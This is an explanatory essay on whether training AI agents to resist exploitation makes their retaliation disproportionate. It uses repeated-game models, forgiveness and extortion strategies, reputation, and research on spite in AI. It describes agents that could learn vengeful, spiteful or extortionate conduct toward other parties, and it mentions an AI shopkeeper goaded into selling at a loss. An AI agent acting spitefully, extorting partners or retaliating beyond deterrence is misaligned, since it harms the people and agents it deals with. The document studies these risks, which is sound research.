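# When training AI to resist exploitation produces disproportionate retaliation

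## The question and how to measure disproportionate retaliation

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying, negotiating, or sharing a resource with others. When two agents serve different people or firms, each can often gain at the other's expense, and an agent that cooperates whatever the other does is easy to exploit. Developers therefore have reason to train agents to respond to bad treatment. But an agent's response can be too strong, and training it to resist exploitation may do nothing to prevent that.

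Some AI agents already give too much away. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in an office lunchroom, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit on agent design, supposes that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that protects their interests than one that always puts the common good first. The stakes may rise soon because, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), dealings between agents could plausibly outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

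*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. This definition sets a minimum level of retaliation but no maximum, so an agent meets it whether it withdraws cooperation for one round or forever.

### The basic game

Researchers usually study the problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game of many rounds in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) uses the usual payoffs. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the partner does (5 against 3, or 1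 against 0), but two cooperators score three times as much as two defectors. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

Because the players meet again, each can base its next move on what the other has done. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but forgives a defection with some fixed probability. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the match.

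Exploitability is how far a partner can push an agent's payoff below the mutual-defection level, which is 100 points in a 100-round match, by defecting while the agent cooperates. The table gives each strategy's shortfall from that level against a partner that always defects. It also gives how much a partner gains or loses by defecting in the first round and cooperating afterward, compared with the 300 points it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

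| Strategy | Shortfall against a constant defector | Partner's gain or loss from one defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | +2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in ten | 10.9 on average | −0.7 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | −295 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are equally hard to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, each loses one point in the first round and nothing afterwards, so a developer who ran only this test would see the same score, 99 points, for both. But a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating loses 1 point against tit-for-tat and 295 against grim trigger. If it instead keeps defecting against grim trigger, it loses 196.

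Noise, the chance that a player carries out or perceives a move wrongly, changes the comparison. In Glynatsi and colleagues' noisy tournaments, each intended move flips with a fixed probability. After one flip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move, and they average 2.5 points a round until another flip occurs. Two grim-trigger players drop to 1 point a round for good. If one move in a hundred flips, the first flip comes after about fifty rounds on average, so a long match between grim-trigger players is mostly punishment for an accident.

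### Three yardsticks

People call retaliation disproportionate for different reasons, and the reasons do not always agree.

One way to measure disproportion is to compare the harm done by retaliation with the harm done by the offence. A cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3 points. If the partner then repents, tit-for-tat's single defection in return makes the partner lose 3 points as well. Under grim trigger, the same partner loses 297 points over the remaining rounds, 99 times the original harm. People seem to judge punishment in a similar way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) quotes a review of revenge research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which reports that people setting a punishment attend more to whether it fits the offence than to whether it prevents further harm.

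Retaliation can also be compared with the minimum deterrent, the smallest retaliation that makes an offence unprofitable. In the strict sense, any retaliation above this minimum is disproportionate. The minimum depends on the offender's gain rather than the victim's loss. Defecting on a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, so any expected loss above 2 points is enough to deter it. Tit-for-tat imposes a loss of 3 points, slightly more than necessary. A player who retaliated against slightly more than two-thirds of defections would deter just as well, provided the partner is sure to meet that player again and values later points as much as present ones.

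The two comparisons can give opposite results. If the victim notices only one defection in four and the offender gains 2 points from each, the penalty for a noticed defection must exceed 8 points to deter the offender. That is nearly three times the harm, so it looks harsh compared with the offence, but it is no more than deterrence requires. If an agent can instead gain 2 points by destroying 100 points of another's property, destroying 100 points in return matches the harm but is about fifty times what deterrence requires.

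Persistence is a separate measure of how long retaliation continues after the partner returns to cooperation. Tit-for-tat stops after one round. Gradual, another strategy that Glynatsi and colleagues describe, answers repeated defections with increasingly long runs of defection, then cooperates for two rounds to let mutual cooperation resume. It is severe with repeat offenders, but its retaliation has a set end, whereas grim trigger never stops retaliating. An agent that keeps defecting on a partner that has gone back to cooperating collects 5 points a round instead of 3, so it may be exploiting the partner rather than retaliating. An experimenter can check by pairing the same agent with a cooperator that has never defected. If the agent defects there too, its defections are not retaliation.

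### Harsh behavior and vengeful motives

All three yardsticks measure conduct, but vengefulness is a motive. A vengeful agent values harm to a wrongdoer for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, treats vengefulness as one form of spite. It defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent that punishes only to deter is therefore not vengeful, even if its punishments are severe.

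How severely an agent retaliates does not establish whether it values revenge. An agent that rarely detects cheating may punish severely for purely practical reasons, and an agent that values revenge may be too weak to take much of it. The distinction between conduct and motive hardly applies to the simplest players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course suggests "vengeful" as a label for a character called Grudger, which plays grim trigger, but Grudger is a one-line rule and has no values. The label might be literally true of a large trained model.

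Experimenters can test for vengefulness by removing the deterrent value of retaliation and checking whether the agent still retaliates. They can let it retaliate in a round it knows is the last, against a partner it will never meet again, with no onlookers, and at a growing loss to itself. People often fail this test. Jackson and colleagues note in their review that players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. A trained agent that fails might value the harm, or it might only be repeating a habit from long matches in which retaliation helped it. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk list better tests for spite as an open problem.

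Motive matters because it affects what happens outside the test. They argue that a spiteful agent is less averse to mutually destructive conflict than other agents are, because it counts the other side's losses as a benefit. They also expect preferences to outlast other features of an agent's behavior, because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish defectors, but they consider vengefulness "a crude instrument" for that purpose and expect carefully calibrated punishment to work better.

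### How training selects behavior

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions followed by better-than-usual reward become more likely. After many repetitions, the agent mostly behaves in ways that earned more reward. Researchers say that training "selects" this behavior, a term that implies nothing about why the behavior was rewarded. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models selection on copies of an agent that have both a task to complete and a rule to follow, warns that successful optimization may produce behavior the designer did not intend.

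In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so the behavior that earns the most reward changes as the copies learn. Piche and colleagues use both current and earlier copies as opponents, because an agent that meets only its latest self can do badly against its older ones. Self-play does not lead to measured reciprocity by default. In experiments going back to Sandholm and Crites (1996), small neural networks that each learned to maximize their own reward tended to end up always defecting. An agent that always defects cannot be exploited, but it is not retaliating, because it defects whatever its partner does.

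Hammond and colleagues compare the adjustment of one model's parameters to the development of a single organism. They compare natural selection to the choices developers, customers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. When agents inherit strategies from one another, the process resembles cultural selection, in which people copy successful neighbors. Cultural selection is also the process behind the hypothesis that herding peoples, whose animals are easy to steal, came to prize violent retaliation. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues summarize, successive generations of language-model agents inherited the strategies that had done well in a repeated social dilemma. Under the same selection rule, Claude populations kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 populations started near 70 percent and declined, and Gemini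 populations were often below 60 percent.

Artificial selection can also be much faster than biological selection, since developers can rewrite an agent's software almost at will and agents can quickly pass on large amounts of information. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants than its rivals, but developers choose what to reward. They can reward a reinforcement learner for its own score alone, in which case it gains nothing from a rival's loss. If an action lowers the agent's score by 1 point and its partner's by 4, training on the agent's own score discourages the action, while training on the difference between the two scores encourages it, because the agent gains 3 points relative to its partner.

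### Who has raised the worry

This difference is central to Hammond and colleagues' warning. They find it plausible that evolution selected conflict-prone dispositions in humans, such as vengefulness and spite toward outsiders, and they argue that competitive training could select similar ones in machines. The conditions they name are selecting agents for their performance relative to others and giving agents directly opposed objectives, as when several must win control of a limited resource. Training on human writing and human feedback can also pass on vengefulness along with other human tendencies. These are conjectures, and whether agents trained on relative performance are in fact more prone to conflict is one of several questions the report listed as largely unanswered.

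The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training might produce spite. In the first, spite works as a commitment device. Other agents yield more readily to an agent they believe will accept large losses to hurt them, and training then reinforces the disposition that produced this belief. This requires that others can observe or infer the disposition. The group cites evolutionary models in which preferences about other players' outcomes gain no advantage when nobody can see them.

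Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If training keeps only the highest scorer in a group, an agent improves its chance of surviving by lowering the others' scores, whatever the others believe about it. An agent that learns by imitating a person who retaliates even at a loss may acquire that person's objective as well as the behavior. Finally, an agent may generalize badly from training in which some retaliation was useful. The researchers suggest that disproportionate human vengeance could have arisen this way, with retaliation spreading beyond the situations where it deters. In machines, the risk is greater when the threat of punishment keeps everyone cooperating, because training then never tests the punishment.

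These routes differ in how closely they relate to resistance to exploitation. The commitment device is a direct product of it, because others leave an agent with a fearsome reputation alone. Faulty generalization can also start from it. Competitive scoring and imitation, however, could make an agent harsh even if nobody had ever tried to exploit it. An agent's harshness is therefore weak evidence that training against exploitation caused it. The group is unsure that developers can reduce spite in badly aligned systems, and it acknowledges that an aligned AI that looks less spiteful may get worse deals from its competitors.

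### What "reliably" would require

Tit-for-tat shows that an agent can be hard to exploit without retaliating excessively. The remaining question is whether training agents to resist exploitation tends to make their retaliation excessive. A test would start with agents built from the same model and trained on the same tasks, expose only some of them to exploitative partners during training, and measure how far each group's retaliation exceeds the minimum needed to deter exploitation. For the answer to be yes, the exposed agents would have to show more excess across multiple training runs, learning algorithms, games and levels of noise, including with partners they never met in training. Their excess would also have to grow as they became less exploitable.

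The answer would be no if ordinary training methods regularly produced agents that are hard to exploit and retaliate near the minimum, even if some other agents were harsh. It would also be no if harshness varied with something else, such as competitive scoring, and did not change when exploitability did. The answer may also be conditional, with disproportionate retaliation appearing only under particular rewards or with particular partners. That could be the most useful result for a developer, since it would indicate which part of the training to change.

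Much of the available evidence on language models comes from the prisoner's dilemma, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives reasons to discount that evidence. The game is far simpler than real dealings, models have probably read about it, rewording it can change how they play even if the payoffs stay the same, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and relabeled the moves A and B, which addresses recognition of the game but not its simplicity. The foundation proposes measuring separate properties of agents across many tasks, and its list of properties has one entry for exploitability and another that covers spite.

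## Repeated-game models of how much retaliation is needed

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of what makes real dealings difficult, but it is simple enough that we can calculate how much retaliation an offence calls for. The comparison of strategies above counted a point in round 90 as much as a point in round 1. For this calculation, later points need to count for less, and game theorists usually do this by multiplying them by a discount factor for each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the players will meet again. If that probability is 0.9 after each round, a match lasts ten rounds on average.

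### The minimum deterrent in numbers

Defecting on a cooperator still gains 2 points, so the partner's response must reduce the offender's payoff by more than 2 points, now discounted to the moment of the offence.

Under tit-for-tat, the partner defects once in return. An offender who cooperates in that next round gets 0 instead of 3, and so loses 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If both players instead defect for two rounds and then return to cooperating, the offender gets 1 instead of 3 in each of those rounds, and loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. Under grim trigger, mutual defection never ends, and the offender loses 2 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 18.

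| Response to one defection | Cost to the offender | Does it outweigh the gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | 1.8 | No |
| One round of tit-for-tat, which the offender accepts | 2.7 | Yes |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 3.42 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 18 | Yes, nine times over |

A partner who can do this arithmetic will not defect against tit-for-tat, a two-round punishment or grim trigger. Players using any of them would therefore have the same record of unbroken cooperation, although an offender would lose more than six times as much under the harshest response as under the mildest one that works. Resisting exploitation requires punishment severe enough to deter defection, but does not limit how severe it can be.

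Some of the theory does not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger. In *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) model "reciprocators", who help a partner until the partner defects, and remark that this rule could be either strategy. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b. Reciprocators resist invasion by constant defectors if the probability of another round is greater than c/b. The condition is the same for both strategies because they differ only in how they treat a partner who resumes cooperating after a defection, which a constant defector never does.

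Harsher punishment is useful when the future counts for less. At a discount factor of 0.6, the offender loses 1.8 points under accepted tit-for-tat and 1.92 points from two rounds of mutual defection, and neither loss is enough to deter. Grim trigger deters because the offender loses 3 points, but below a discount factor of 0.5 even grim trigger fails. Harsher punishment is also useful when detection is poor. If the victim notices only one defection in four, deterrence requires an 8-point penalty. Six rounds of mutual defection exceed that (8.4 points), so the punishment can still stop after six rounds. A player who expects few further meetings, or who misses most offences, may therefore need a response that would be grossly excessive elsewhere.

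### What accidents cost

So far, making a harsh threat hasn't lowered a player's payoff, because the threat works and the player never carries it out. With noise, accidents can trigger retaliation, and the harsher the retaliation, the more both players lose from each accident.

Retaliation after accidents can greatly lower the scores of two tit-for-tat players. After one accidental defection they take turns defecting, as in the noisy tournaments described earlier. The next accident is equally likely to turn an intended defection into cooperation, which restores mutual cooperation, or an intended cooperation into defection, which leaves both defecting. From mutual defection, another accident starts the alternation again. Over a long match, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half with one player exploiting the other. Each player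 averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points a round. This average holds whether one move in ten goes wrong or one in a million, because when accidents are rarer, feuds start less often but last longer.

Two grim-trigger players do worse, and quickly if errors are common. If each player errs in 10 percent of rounds, a round passes without an error with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first error therefore comes after about five rounds on average (1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3), and both players intend to defect from then on. Two players who ignored every accident and always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points a round at the same error rate, only 0.11 less than without errors. Nearly all of the grim-trigger players' loss therefore comes from how they respond to errors, not from the errors themselves.

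### Forgiveness that still deters

Generous tit-for-tat limits this damage by letting some defections pass. How many it can let pass depends on how tempting defection is to the partner. Let g be the probability of forgiving a defection, and let T, R, P and S be the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R. In the next round, the strategy retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the partner then loses R − S. The partner gains nothing overall by defecting as long as (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

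A partner could also defect in every round, earning T whenever the player forgives and P otherwise. This beats steady cooperation if g is greater than (R − P)/(T − P). The highest safe rate of forgiveness is therefore

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Molander derived this rate in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund brought it into evolutionary models in 1992. With the usual payoffs, the first term is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so a player can forgive up to one defection in three. At exactly one-third, the partner is indifferent between defecting once and cooperating throughout, so a cautious player would forgive slightly less often. The formula treats later points as equal to present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the offender loses 2.7 points to retaliation instead of 3, and the limit falls to about 26 percent.

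Win-stay, lose-shift can recover from an accidental defection without randomness. It repeats its last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). If two players using it are cooperating and one defects by accident, the victim gets 0 and switches to defection, while the offender gets 5 and defects again. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

This amounts to one round of mutual defection, the punishment that takes 1.8 points from the offender and so just fails to deter. A constant defector averages 3 points a round against win-stay, lose-shift, the same as a cooperator, because it gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. If win-stay, lose-shift defects by accident against a partner who always cooperates, it gets 5 points, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. The partner has done nothing to provoke retaliation, though an observer might mistake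 the defection for a grudge.

The next table shows each strategy's average score in a long match against a copy of itself when one move in a hundred goes wrong. It also shows each strategy's long-run shortfall against a constant defector when no moves go wrong.

| Strategy | Average against its copy, 1% errors | Long-run shortfall per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 1 |
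| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | 2.97 | 0.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 0 |

The two strategies that a constant defector cannot exploit in the long run also handle accidents worst, but even a small error rate makes their scores differ by more than a point per round.

The conflict between the two columns is avoidable. Ohtsuki and Nowak list contrite tit-for-tat among the well-known strategies for the game. After defecting by accident, a player using it accepts one retaliation without hitting back, so two such players recover quickly while still answering deliberate defections in full. This depends on both players knowing who made the mistake. If one misperceives a move, each may blame the other, and contrition no longer helps.

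Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found, in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, that cooperation requires even more forgiveness when players have several partners at once and their experience with one affects how they treat another. Otherwise, a player may retaliate against one partner for another's defection.

### When punishment is a separate move

In all these strategies, a player retaliates by withholding cooperation. Real agents can often do something worse, such as damaging a partner's property at some loss to themselves. *Direct Reciprocity with Costly Punishment* (Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2009) adds such a move to the repeated prisoner's dilemma to see whether evolution would favor it.

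In the model, players can cooperate, defect or punish in each round, and each player's choice depends on what the partner did in the previous round. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. A player who defects gains 1 point, and the partner loses 1. In one of the main settings, a player who punishes loses 1 point, and the partner loses 4. In the simulations, the players in a population of 50 play one another and then tend to copy whoever scored well, but occasionally adopt a random new strategy. Some runs lasted 20 million generations.

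At every setting Rand and colleagues tried, players answered defection with defection more often than with costly punishment, even when punishing reduced their own payoff much less than cooperating did. Punishment became more common as it did more harm to the offender and less common as it took more from the punisher, but it did not make cooperation evolve where ordinary reciprocity could not. The likely reason is that withholding cooperation already lowers the offender's payoff and spares the player the loss from helping, so giving up more to hurt the offender adds little deterrence.

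Selection in these simulations discouraged escalation to a more harmful kind of retaliation but produced little forgiveness. Players returned cooperation for cooperation, but they seldom cooperated after a partner had defected or punished them, although the mathematical analysis had identified more forgiving Nash equilibria (sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone).

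*When Punishment Pays* argues that studies of this design build their result into their assumptions. In these studies, a player must choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas in most models a player can cooperate first and then decide whether to punish. The studies also cover only pairs, where tit-for-tat already secures full cooperation and further harm can only waste points. In a larger group, a member who stops contributing hurts everyone, including those who contributed, so retaliation aimed at the offender may be worth giving up points for.

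The objection limits the result to dealings between two parties. Two agents negotiating a contract can each withdraw from the other, and the simulations suggest that they have little need for anything harsher. But ten agents sharing a water supply cannot punish one member by overusing the water themselves. They may need a separate sanction, which would count as a minimum deterrent only if it matched the offender's gain.

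### Extortion and the success of generosity

An agent can also resist exploitation while treating even a cooperative partner badly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies, which they called "zero-determinant", that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores whatever the partner does. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

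A player using an extortion strategy uses this control to take a larger share. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times the partner's. In one such strategy, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after mutual defection. The partner scores highest by always cooperating, which earns the partner about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. If the partner resists by cooperating less, both scores fall. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, but its factor of 1 gives both players equal gains.

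An extortioner's long-run payoff never falls below the payoff for mutual defection, so it scores perfectly on a test for exploitability. But against a partner that always cooperates, it defects in about two of every thirteen rounds that follow mutual cooperation. The partner has done nothing to provoke these defections, so they are exploitation rather than retaliation.

Press and Dyson assumed a partner who adjusts to improve its own score and takes the extortioner's strategy as fixed. A partner who realizes that the extortioner might change can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, which lowers both scores. Extortion also does badly against other extortioners. Each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they end up at mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*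 (2012) argues that extortioners could avoid this by recognizing one another, but only briefly, because opposing strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes generous strategies in the same family. These strategies cooperate fully with a cooperator, and if cooperation breaks down, they accept a larger loss than the partner suffers. They therefore score below defectors in direct matches. But in simulated populations where players copied successful strategies, generous strategies replaced extortioners and then resisted replacement. When populations could evolve any strategy with one round of memory, all but very small ones spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

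The model also shows how much retaliation such strategies need. For every point by which a generous player's payoff falls short of the payoff for full cooperation, its partner's falls short by some fraction of a point. If the fraction is zero, the partner loses nothing by defecting, which is the boundary of deterrence. If it is one, both lose equally, as under tit-for-tat. Stewart and Plotkin proved that in a population of N players under weak selection, a generous strategy resists every rival strategy if the fraction is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), or about 0.51 for a population of 100.

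Their simulations used a game in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3. In that game, generous tit-for-tat could forgive up to two-thirds of defections before defecting became profitable. Under their condition, the maximum is much lower.

| Population size | Highest robust rate of forgiveness |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 28% |

So a strategy that must survive competition needs to retaliate more than twice as often as deterrence alone requires, at least in this game. When generous players retaliate just enough to deter defection, a defector earns as much from them as they earn from one another, while lowering their scores. Selection depends on relative scores, so lowering theirs gives the defector an advantage. The advantage is greatest in a small population, where each victim is a larger share of the competition. Selection can therefore favor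 retaliating more than deterrence requires, but still much less than grim trigger does. In a population of 100, a robust player leaves more than a quarter of defections unpunished.

People also seem to respond better to generosity. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, participants cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds with extortionate strategies and 67.7 percent with generous ones, although the incentives to cooperate were similar. The generous strategies also earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

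### Punishments that training never triggers

These evolutionary results depend on strategies meeting defectors, mutants and mistakes often enough for excessive retaliation to lower their payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers training in which this does not happen. Suppose two learning agents have settled into cooperation because each would answer a defection with grim trigger. Neither defects, so neither punishes, and the severity of the punishment never affects their rewards. The group concludes that training would not select against such a harsh response.

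In a 100-round match without errors, two grim-trigger players earn 300 points each, as do two tit-for-tat players and two unconditional cooperators. A learning algorithm that receives only these scores cannot distinguish the strategies. They differ only in off-path behavior, meaning what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Similarly, Rasmusen (2006) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, every Nash equilibrium has the players defecting in each round they actually play, but their strategies may call for cooperation at points that play never reaches.

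The argument shows that harsh retaliation can survive training, but it doesn't show that training produces it. A mild response that is never used would be just as safe from correction. Harshness is the likelier outcome only if something else favors it, such as a period of exploitation early in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that simplicity might favor it, because a model may learn a general preference for punishing wrongdoers more easily than a method for working out the right punishment each time.

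Training does trigger some punishments, because reinforcement learners explore by sometimes acting at random, and a random defection in a peaceful match sets off whatever response the partner has. If one move in 100 is a random defection, about 87 percent of 100-round matches contain at least one, and grim trigger drastically lowers scores. But exploration usually declines as training goes on. At one random defection in 100,000 moves, only about one match in 500 contains any, and mutual grim trigger lowers each player's score by an average of about 0.2 points out of 300. A difference that small could easily be lost among the other fluctuations in reward.

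Another weakness of the reply is that accidents, even when common, trigger the punishment without necessarily rewarding agents for softening it. After an accident between two grim-trigger players, an agent that tries to make peace gets 0 points instead of 1, because its partner keeps defecting. Each agent therefore learns to keep retaliating, which is the best response to what the other does. Both would gain if they became more forgiving together, but neither gains by going first.

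*Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (Komatsu, 2026) provides a test of how far exploration removes needless retaliation. In the harmony game, cooperating earns more points than defecting whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Since nobody gains by defecting, no deterrent is needed and any retaliation is excessive.

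Pairs of agents played this game using Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates as it plays. Some pairs began with empty tables, and others with tables that made them play win-stay, lose-shift, which answers a defection with a defection even in this game. Komatsu started the agents either with completely random moves that gradually became less random, or with only 2 percent random moves. Komatsu ran each combination of starting table and randomness 1,000 times.

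| Starting table | Initial random moves | Runs ending with both always cooperating | Runs ending with both playing win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Empty | 2% | 823 | 64 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2% | 1 | 999 |

Heavy exploration removed the needless retaliation every time, and light exploration almost never did. The lightly exploring agents had regular chances to reconsider, because every 100 steps Komatsu reset the remembered previous round to one of the four possible outcomes at random, and win-stay, lose-shift retaliates after two of those four. They kept retaliating because the best reply to a partner who plays that strategy is to retaliate at the same time and then resume cooperation together. Komatsu suggests that heavy exploration works because a partner who moves at random makes cooperation the best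 choice in every situation. If so, exploration has to make the partner's moves less predictable, and triggering the retaliation is not enough.

This result supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's concern about persistence more than its example of a grim trigger that training leaves untouched, because an excessive response can survive even when agents use it regularly during training. The experiment is weaker evidence that such responses arise by themselves, since agents that began with empty tables mostly learned to cooperate unconditionally, even with little exploration. The retaliation also lasted only one round, and the learners were far simpler than language models. But a language model begins this kind of training with habits from earlier training, so the runs with a prior strategy are the closer comparison. Whether learning agents develop grim-like play in games where defection is tempting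 is a separate empirical question.

### Scoring agents against one another

In the calculation at the start of this section, deterrence worked because the offender was scored on its own points and retaliation reduced them. Deterrence fails if a developer instead scores agents by the difference between their points and their partner's. That difference is 0 under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so grim trigger's endless mutual defection, which took 18 points from the offender before, no longer lowers its score.

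For example, a constant defector playing 100 rounds against tit-for-tat or grim trigger earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, finishing with 104 points to its partner's 99. It would have earned 300 by cooperating, but if it is scored by the difference, it has won by 5. No threat to withhold cooperation could have deterred it, because cooperation has no value under this scoring.

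Relative scoring also rewards harm that deters nobody. Two agents might cooperate for 100 rounds, finish with 300 points each, and only then be able to take the earlier action that lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and its partner's by 4. The match is over, they will never meet again and nobody else is watching, so the harm cannot change anyone's future behavior. An agent scored by the difference between their totals would still go from a tie to a 3-point lead by taking the action.

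The strength of this incentive depends on the number of competitors. Suppose the developer compares each agent's score with the average of the others, and an agent gives up 1 point to destroy 4 of one rival's. In a group of three, this lowers the average by 2, for a net gain of 1. In a group of five the net gain is zero, and in a group of ten the agent loses more than half a point. If giving up 1 point destroyed 4 points for every rival at once, the agent would gain 3 in a group of any size. So the danger is greatest in head-to-head contests, in small groups, and wherever one action can damage many rivals.

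*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) names the strategies suited to the two ways of scoring "partners" and "rivals". A partner is designed to reach the mutual-cooperation payoff and to ensure that nobody profits by departing from it. A rival is designed never to score less than its opponent. Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategies are partners. They regularly score less than defectors, so they would be eliminated from a knockout tournament in their first match against one, but they do well when scored on their total payoff across a large population.

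The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommends that when models interact in training, developers select them on absolute rather than relative performance. This removes the reward for pointless harm only if no later stage compares the models with each other. If a developer rewards each agent for its own points in training but then keeps whichever one finishes first in a match among them, an agent again benefits as much from a rival's loss as from its own gain.

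## Models of reputation and honor

An agent scored only on its own points gets no reward for harm that serves no purpose, but it may still gain by retaliating heavily when others are watching. In most of the models above, retaliation could change only one partner's behavior. With an audience, a single act may deter many future offenders, so retaliating can gain the agent far more than it originally lost.

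### How an audience changes the calculation

Suppose a thief takes an animal worth 1 point from a herder, and the herder would lose 4 points in time, injury and risk by retaliating. If nobody hears about it and the thief never comes back, the herder does better not to retaliate. But suppose ten other thieves are watching. Each will later take 1 point unless deterred, and retaliation deters each with a probability of one half. By retaliating, the herder loses 4 points now but expects to save 5 later.

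Retaliation is worthwhile if the number of onlookers, multiplied by the probability of deterring each one and by the amount each would take, is greater than the loss from retaliating. Small changes in these quantities can change whether retaliation is worthwhile.

| Situation | Expected saving | Net result of retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Ten thieves watch | 5 | +1 |
| Six thieves watch | 3 | −1 |
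| Ten thieves hear of it, but three in ten credit the wrong herder | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Ten thieves watch but come one per round, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Nobody watches | 0 | −4 |

Giving up 4 points to punish a theft of 1 is disproportionate to the offence, but it may or may not be more than deterrence requires. If a milder response that used 1 point deterred each of the ten thieves with a probability of 0.3, it would save 3 points, for a net gain of 2. The harsher response saves 5 points but uses 4, for a net gain of only 1. To show that harsh retaliation is the minimum deterrent, a model has to compare it with milder retaliation as well as with none, but most models of honor compare it only with none.

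Onlookers must also interpret the retaliation as the herder intends. *Culture Clash*, a study of conflict between groups, distinguishes reputations for punishing wrongs from reputations for cooperating. Either can sustain cooperation within a group, but tension can spread when members of groups that rely on different kinds of reputation meet. One likely reason is that an onlooker who tracks only cooperation will count a justified punishment as an uncooperative act.

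In honor cultures, onlookers may think better of a person who retaliates. According to *Two of a Kind* (Handfield and Thrasher, 2019), people in these cultures see revenge as evidence that the avenger will also return favors, and those who have lost honor regain it by defiance rather than apology. Forgiveness that helps two players recover from an accident could therefore damage the forgiver's standing with everyone else. These effects matter for an AI agent only if later partners can see its record and tell that they are dealing with the same agent.

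### Hawks, doves and retaliators

Reputation matters most when fighting back leaves the victim worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a constant defector raises a player's payoff from 0 to 1, so the player benefits even if nobody else sees it. Biologists usually model fights over territory or food with the hawk-dove game, also called Chicken, in which two players want the same resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove backs down if the other player fights. *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a player's worst outcome in this game comes when both players are aggressive, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it comes from cooperating with a defector.

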